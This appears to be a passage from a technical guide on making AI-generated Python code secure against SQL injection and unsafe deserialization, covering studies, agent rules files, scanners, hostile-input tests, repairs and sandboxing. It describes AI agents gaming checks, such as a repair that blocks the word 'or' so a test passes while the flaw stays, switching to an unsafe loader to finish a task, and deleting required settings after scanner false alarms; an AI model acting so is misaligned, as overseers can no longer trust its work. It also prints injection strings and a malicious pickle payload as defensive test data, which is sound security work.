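Dai and colleagues found that methods for making generated code more secure can also stop it from working. They tested four methods on about 2,300 Python tasks, checking function and security on the same answers. The methods were CodeGuard+; SafeCoder; SVEN, which steers a model with a trained prefix; and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong. On one of the two task sets, applying a method broke an average of 42% of the answers that had been both working and secure. The researchers also read the answers from one model that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. In 60% to 92% of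 them, depending on the method, the model had left out the risky code.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. Between 37% and 60% of the answers that counted as secure didn't work. Their standard required an answer to satisfy two scanners, a language model and the tests, so some good answers probably failed it.

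The main reply has been to accept the criticism and measure both properties together, as SEEK and SecPI do. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) argues that separate benchmarks give an inaccurate picture of how far anyone can trust the code. Here are four methods by the joint measure, per 100 answers. The benchmarks differ, so the before and after figures are comparable only within a row:

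| Method | Model | Work | Work and are secure | Work but are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74 → 72 | 43 → 47 | 31 → 25 |
| SEEK | Gemma 4 31B | 94 → 90 | 65 → 77 | 29 → 12 |
| SafeCoder | CodeLlama 7B | 31 → 15 | 14 → 7 | 17 → 8 |
| PromSec | GPT-4o | 60 → 46 | 38 → 36 | 23 → 11 |

All four methods reduce the number of working but insecure answers, but SafeCoder and PromSec also reduce the number of answers that are both working and secure. The reminder and SEEK increase that number, though they also produce a few more failures.

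That tradeoff seems worthwhile because a broken function usually fails its tests, and an agent can try again, while an insecure one passes them and may reach users. Dai and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against the older methods and much weaker against the newer ones, though most of the evidence on both sides comes from small open models. A commercial model that already writes working code 95% of the time may gain or lose less.

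### Which measure suits which flaw

Current models usually write placeholders without being asked, so training or retrieval to fix ordinary queries would be a waste. Most of the remaining problems come from cases that placeholders can't handle, such as column names, and from projects full of old string-built queries. A helper with an allow-list handles the column names, and replacing the old queries removes bad examples that the model could copy.

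With unsafe loading, the model has a weaker habit of writing the safe call, and the surrounding code matters more. An imported `Loader` can determine which call the model writes, so deleting the import may help more than any instruction. The team also has to specify what the code should do when the safe loader rejects a file. Further training could strengthen the safe habit, and a security test should work well as the reward for this flaw, but usually only the model's developer can do that training.

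### Instructions for a database module

A rules file for a project that uses SQLite might contain this:

```
Database code
- Send every query through fetch_all in app/db.py. Write each value as ?
  and pass it in params, even if it came from our own database.
- Choose column names, table names and sort directions from a dictionary
  in the source code, as list_users does. Never use JSON keys as column names.
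- Some older queries build SQL from strings. Do not copy them. List any
  that you find in your final message.
- Test each new search with the inputs o'brien and x' OR 'a'='a.
```

The file should contain only safe code, since insecure examples did so badly as prompts. `list_users` is a real function in the project that the agent can open and imitate:

```python
USER_ORDER: dict[str, LiteralString] = {"name": "username", "joined": "id"}

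def list_users(cur, role, sort):
    column = USER_ORDER.get(sort, "username")
    return fetch_all(
        cur,
        f"SELECT id, username FROM users WHERE role = ? ORDER BY {column}",
        (role,),
    )
```

The annotation on the dictionary marks its values as coming from the source code, so the type checker accepts this f-string but still rejects one that contains `sort`. If a user needs to sort by another column, the agent adds a line to the dictionary, and the reviewer can see which column became available.

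### Instructions for a file-loading module

```
File loading
- Save settings and results as JSON. Load them with load_json in app/files.py,
  which checks the fields.
- Read YAML with yaml.safe_load.
- Load model weights from safetensors files, or use torch.load with
  weights_only=True.
- If a safe loader rejects a file, stop and report the error. Do not change
  the loader or its arguments to get past it.
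- The application does not read pickle files. Convert old ones with
  tools/convert_pickle.py.
```

The fourth rule is the most likely to be missing from a team's own list. Without it, an agent can follow the first three until a file fails to load and then switch to an unsafe loader to finish the task.

Old pickle files need a separate plan, because a team that bans `pickle` but still has a folder of them will soon get a request to load one. The conversion script can use the restricted unpickler from earlier, which accepts plain values and dates:

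```python
import json, sys
from pathlib import Path
from legacy import DateUnpickler

for name in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(name, "rb") as f:
        data = DateUnpickler(f).load()
    Path(name).with_suffix(".json").write_text(json.dumps(data, default=str))
```

Someone should run it once, in a container without network access, on files whose origin the team knows. If it stops at a forbidden name, a person, not the agent, should decide whether that class belongs on the allow-list, for the same reason that the agent shouldn't change loaders.

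Converting to JSON also turns tuples into lists and numeric dictionary keys into text, and this script turns dates into text. The code that reads the files may need small changes, so it is worth comparing a few converted files with the originals. The team can then delete the pickles, the script and the restricted unpickler, so that no unpickling code remains in the project for an agent to copy.

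## How to find and repair the flaws that remain

Even with good instructions, a model will sometimes write an unsafe query or loader, so a team needs checks between generation and release. It makes sense to run them in increasing order of effort: pattern rules, data-flow analysis, tests with hostile inputs, and finally review by a second model or a person.

### Pattern rules on four snippets

A pattern rule reports code that has a certain shape, wherever its data come from. Bandit's rules for the two flaws work this way. Semgrep has pattern rules and also rules that track data, while CodeQL's rules for both flaws track data. Suppose a Flask website contains these four snippets:

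```python
name = request.args["name"]          # text from a visitor

# 1. the visitor's text in a query
cur.execute(f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE username = '{name}'")

# 2. the programmer's own text in a query
COLUMNS = "id, username, role"
cur.execute(f"SELECT {COLUMNS} FROM users WHERE username = ?", (name,))

# 3. a pickle that the program saved earlier
results = pickle.load(open("cache.pkl", "rb"))

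# 4. YAML that the visitor sent
settings = yaml.load(request.get_data(), Loader=yaml.Loader)
```

Going by the definitions of the rules, the results should be:

| Snippet | Vulnerable? | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | reports it | reports it |
| 2 | no | reports it | passes it |
| 3 | only if somebody else can write the file | reports it | passes it |
| 4 | yes | reports it | reports it |

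For SQL, Bandit's *B608* rule flags strings that look like queries and are built with `+`, `%`, `.format` or an f-string. Findings have medium confidence if the string is built inside an `execute` call and low confidence otherwise. Many teams hide low-confidence findings, which would hide the one for the first `find_user` function in this guide, because it builds its query on one line and runs it on the next.

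Semgrep's rule for raw SQL, *sqlalchemy-execute-raw-query*, covers a query built earlier in the same function. The copy in mcp-server-semgrep matches any object with an `execute` method, not just SQLAlchemy objects, and its metadata lists its confidence as low. The rule appears to have produced most of the SQL injection findings in the ChatGPT conversations.

For pickle, Bandit's *blacklist_calls* uses a list of function names, such as `pickle.load` and `shelve.open`, so it misses any function that nobody has added. It missed `pandas.read_pickle` until a contributor noticed, and the list still lacks `joblib.load` and `numpy.load`.

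For YAML, Bandit's *B506* reports unsafe uses of `yaml.load` and suggests `yaml.safe_load`. Bandit labels these findings CWE-20, so filtering its output for CWE-502 will miss them. Semgrep's rule, which CodeAnt AI's *Deserialization* reproduces, names `yaml.unsafe_load` and the three unsafe loaders `Loader`, `CLoader` and `UnsafeLoader`.

### Following data from source to sink

Data-flow analysis reports a path from a source, such as `request.args`, to a sink, such as `cur.execute`, unless the path includes a sanitizer. A sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe, such as converting a value to an integer. The tool uses lists of known sources, sinks and sanitizers.

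This is why CodeQL passes the second snippet, where the varying text is a constant. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asked why CodeQL had missed a query that Bandit flagged. A maintainer replied that building a string is harmless until something runs it as SQL, and that text written into the program counts as safe. CodeQL also had no description of the data library pandas, so it did not recognize a pandas call that sent a query to the database as a sink.

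Newly generated code often has no source of untrusted input for a data-flow rule to trace. If nothing calls `find_user(cur, name)` yet, the rule has nothing to report. A team can scan again once the function has a caller, or add a small web handler that passes it a request value.

In a second-order injection, stored data reach the vulnerable query through a database read. CodeQL doesn't treat database reads as sources by default, so it misses the flaw. A setting adds databases and local files to the sources. It would make CodeQL report the third snippet, but it also causes more false alarms.

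Most false alarms come from sanitizers that the tool doesn't recognise, such as a project's own checking function. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) points out that suppressing one alert leaves the rule unchanged. The alarm will therefore return the next time a model writes code that calls the same function. Describing the function to the tool takes longer but prevents these false alarms wherever the function is used.

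### How often the scanners are right

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two scanners with human judgment on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote the programs for 108 tasks, criticising and improving its own drafts. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task was meant to provoke, and a second checked a tenth of them and almost always agreed. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

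| | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) | Secure programs flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| Both tools | 30% | 76% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the 39%. Semgrep flagged about 40% of the programs, which is close to the true rate only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. Nearly half of its flags were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the insecure programs.

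How well scanners find flaws depends heavily on the tasks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared the findings of Semgrep and Bandit with the results of security tests and attacks. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those. On RiskyPy, whose designers had chosen tasks that set off scanners, they flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. Among DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's web applications, attacks succeeded against 39% of those the scanners flagged and 41% of all working ones, so flagged applications were no more likely to be vulnerable to the attacks.

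All these figures combine many types of weakness. Scanners should be better at finding string-built queries and unsafe loaders than most other flaws, because both follow recognisable patterns.

It is less clear whether a second scanner helps. For *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran five scanners on 534 generated programs, reviewed all 1,173 findings and confirmed 175. Of those, 137 were each found by only one scanner, which suggests running several. But three of the five scanners handle only one of the study's two languages, so they had less chance to find the same flaws as the others. Cankurt also judged the findings alone and published the results on his own website. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL found little that Semgrep had missed.

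### The findings a reviewer has to read

Suppose a model has written 1,000 functions that query a database or load a file, and 5% of them are insecure. Applying the rates measured by Firouzi and Ghafari gives:

| Report a function if | Real flaws caught, of 50 | False alarms | Findings to read per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 17 | 102 | 7 |
| Semgrep flags it | 27 | 303 | 12 |
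| either flags it | 29 | 347 | 13 |
| both flag it | 15 | 58 | 5 |

The last column comes from this formula, where *d* is the share of insecure functions, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

```
findings per real flaw = 1 + (1 - d) × f / (d × r)
```

With CodeQL, a reviewer reads 1.5 findings per real flaw when 39% of the functions are insecure, 7 when 5% are, and 32 when 1% are. The scanner is equally accurate in all three cases. As a team's model gets safer, its reviewers will therefore read more false alarms for each real flaw, and the team may be tempted to switch the scanner off.

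At three minutes per finding, reviewing the findings in the CodeQL row takes six hours, and reviewing those in the Semgrep row takes more than sixteen. Running both tools catches two more flaws than Semgrep alone but produces 46 more findings, and it still misses 21 of the 50 flaws. These estimates use false-alarm rates from tasks meant to provoke mistakes, so real projects may do better. A team can replace the numbers with its own after reading a hundred findings.

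Reviewers can also start with findings where data from a web request can reach the flagged code. Unsafe loaders come next, whatever their source, because switching to a safe loader is often quicker than working out who can write the file. String-built queries with no known input source can come last.

### Tests with hostile inputs

The `search_is_safe` and `loader_is_safe` tests from earlier also work as release checks in a project's test suite. Each search needs tests with the hostile name, a name like `o'brien`, and an attack through every other argument, including the sort column. For stored data, a test can register a user with a hostile name and then open each page that displays that user's records.

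An attack string covers only one way in, but a test can also check directly that the text of the query stays the same:

```python
class Recorder:
    def __init__(self, cur):
        self.cur = cur
        self.texts = []

    def execute(self, query, params=()):
        self.texts.append(query)
        return self.cur.execute(query, params)

    def __getattr__(self, attribute):
        return getattr(self.cur, attribute)

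def text_is_fixed(find_user):
    first, second = Recorder(new_database()), Recorder(new_database())
    find_user(first, "bob")
    find_user(second, "carol")
    return first.texts == second.texts
```

One test for SQL injection calls a function with two ordinary names and compares the query texts it sends to the database. A function that pastes the name into the query sends two different texts and fails. Neither name is an attack, so the tester doesn't have to think of any. The test can raise a false alarm if a function runs a second query only when it finds a match for the name. An empty function passes, so the test belongs alongside the ordinary tests.

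### Review by a second model or a person

Experienced reviewers can disagree about whether code is secure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to label the same 50 generated programs as secure or not. They agreed on 33 programs. One called 30 secure and the other 17. GPT-5.1 also labeled the programs, and it agreed with one engineer on 37 and with the other on 36, slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

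Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, probably because they looked for one named weakness in each program. A review request should be just as specific. "Can anyone outside the program change the text of this query?" usually has one right answer, whereas the answer to "Is this code secure?" is a matter of opinion. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) made its request specific by giving GPT-4o a list of six weaknesses that included CWE-89 and CWE-502.

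General-purpose review can miss serious flaws. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested Copilot's review feature, which in the SQL injection case reviewed four of nine files and commented only on spelling. Newer models are much better, and when asked, agents in the experiments by Sun and colleagues usually found the flaws they had copied. It makes sense to measure a reviewer by hiding ten string-built queries and ten unsafe loaders among a hundred safe functions, then counting how many of the flaws it finds and how many safe functions it wrongly flags.

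A model can also sort a scanner's findings. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a system called SAST-Genius that removed 91% of false alarms this way. In the CodeQL row above, that would leave 9 false alarms and 17 real flaws, or 1.5 findings per real flaw. But a filter that dismissed everything would remove 100% of false alarms, so a team also needs to know how many real flaws the model dismissed.

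Reviewers' time is best spent on questions the other checks can't settle, such as who can write to a storage bucket or whether one customer's query may return another customer's orders.

### Repairing a query

A repair often has to change several things at once. This query has a pasted value, a wildcard inside the quotation marks and a pasted column name:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT id, username FROM users "
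            f"WHERE username LIKE '{prefix}%' ORDER BY {sort}")
```

After the repair, the quotation marks are gone, the wildcard is part of the value, and the column comes from an allow-list:

```python
column = {"name": "username", "joined": "id"}.get(sort, "username")
cur.execute(f"SELECT id, username FROM users "
            f"WHERE username LIKE ? ORDER BY {column}", (prefix + "%",))
```

Bandit will report the repaired version too. A person who understands the allow-list should dismiss the finding, with a comment saying why.

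The opposite result, a repair that satisfies a test and leaves the flaw, is more dangerous. Suppose an agent learns that `search_is_safe` fails on `x' OR 'a'='a` and returns this:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    if "or" in name.lower():
        return []
    query = f"SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = '{name}'"
    return cur.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The test passes, and an ordinary search for `bob` still works. But nobody can find a user named gordon any more, and `x' UNION SELECT id, username, role FROM users --` still returns every user. `text_is_fixed` catches this repair. Whoever checks a repair should use at least one attack that the repairer hasn't seen.

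### Replacing stored pickles

In a running program, switching from `pickle.loads` to `json.loads` makes every stored pickle unreadable. Models and people often solve this with a fallback:

```python
def load_session(data):
    try:
        return json.loads(data)
    except ValueError:
        return pickle.loads(data)      # old sessions
```

The fallback leaves the function as vulnerable as before, because an attacker only has to send a pickle. A test can confirm this by passing the bytes `b"cos\nmkdir\n(S'marker'\ntR."` to the function and then checking for a folder named `marker`.

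A safer migration avoids having a loader that accepts both formats:

1. Delete what the program can rebuild. Caches refill themselves, and users who lose a session can log in again.
2. Release the version that writes and reads only JSON, in a new column or folder, and stop every server that runs the old one. Otherwise the old servers go on producing pickles.
3. Convert the remaining pickles with a script like the one described earlier, check that no records are missing, and delete the originals.

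Backups need a note as well. If somebody restores last year's copy, the pickles come back, and the new loader will rightly reject them.

### Letting a model repair what a scanner finds

In August 2026, Surikov described an automatic pipeline for finding and repairing these flaws. Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks covering nine weaknesses, including SQL injection and unsafe deserialization. CodeQL and Bandit scanned each program, and a model reviewed it separately. The pipeline added background on each weakness, such as real cases from MITRE's catalogue, then asked the model that had written the code to repair it, and scanned it again.

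Repairs based only on the model's review reduced the scanners' findings by 42%. When the repairing model also saw the scanners' findings, the reduction was 57%. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding that was new to the program, so a second scan after a repair is essential. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest findings left after repair, with an average of 0.48 per program.

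Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, and judged the repairs with the same scanners that had guided them. Lunghi and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They tried several ways of feeding scanner findings back to three models. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no findings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2 of them.

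One method, called Steering, runs Semgrep after every line the model writes. When a rule fires, Steering deletes the flagged line, adds the finding and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times the usual number of output tokens. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own program, with no scanner, did almost as well (63.5%) but used 18 times the tokens. The two weaker models did not improve significantly, and they often broke programs when a fix required restructuring the code.

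Fixes that change only a line or two worked best, which is encouraging for fixes such as adding placeholders or switching to `yaml.safe_load`. False alarms were the main danger. One Semgrep rule flags servers that listen on every network address, even though some task specifications required this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, making the applications unreachable, although the prompt told them to put the task first. A model that receives a false alarm about an allow-listed sort column might similarly replace the column with a placeholder, and the list would silently stop sorting. Someone should therefore dismiss false alarms before passing the remaining warnings to an agent.

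### Agents' fixes in published advisories

Developers already use agents to repair real vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* searched 35,774 GitHub-reviewed security advisories for ones that cite a commit crediting an AI tool. It found 448, plus 21 whose cited commits only added an agent's settings or instructions. Together they made up 1.0% of the advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those published in the first nine months of 2026. Their monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September 2026.

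About half of the advisories were for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, a share similar to that of other advisories from the same months. The most common weaknesses were requests that an attacker can redirect to internal servers (CWE-918) and file paths that lead outside the intended folder (CWE-22). Neither SQL injection nor unsafe deserialization was among the most frequent. The study counted fixes without assessing whether they were correct, and some of the cited commits may contain tests or release notes instead of the repair.

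GitHub's alerts about vulnerable libraries depend on reviews of security advisories. For advisories that projects publish on GitHub themselves, the median wait for a review grew from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41 days in September, whether or not an agent had helped with the fix. A team that loads files with PyTorch or a similar library should therefore follow the project's own announcements as well as GitHub's alerts.

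### Limiting the damage

Some flaws will pass every check, so the program should have as little power as it can work with. For a database, that means giving each part of the application its own restricted role, like the chatbot's role earlier. PostgreSQL can also limit a role to particular columns:

```sql
CREATE ROLE web_search LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT (id, username, role) ON users TO web_search;
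```

If the search page uses this account, an attacker who injects SQL can still list every user but can't read their password hashes. Queries have to name their columns, because `SELECT *` now fails. The login page needs its own account, and the account that owns the tables should be used only for changing their structure.

For files, the equivalent is to load them in a process that has nothing worth stealing. Starting a second Python process is not enough, since it runs under the same user account and can read the same files. A container can be much more restricted:

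```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
  --user 65534 --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  -v "$PWD/upload.pkl:/in.pkl:ro" loader python convert.py /in.pkl
```

The `loader` image contains only Python and the necessary libraries, and `convert.py` loads the pickle and prints its contents as JSON. The main program reads that output with `json.loads` and checks it against a schema, because a malicious pickle can print anything. The main program should also stop the container after a time limit. A container shares the host's kernel, so a virtual machine is safer for files from strangers. Neither the container nor the virtual machine should hold passwords or access keys, since a malicious pickle could copy them into the output.
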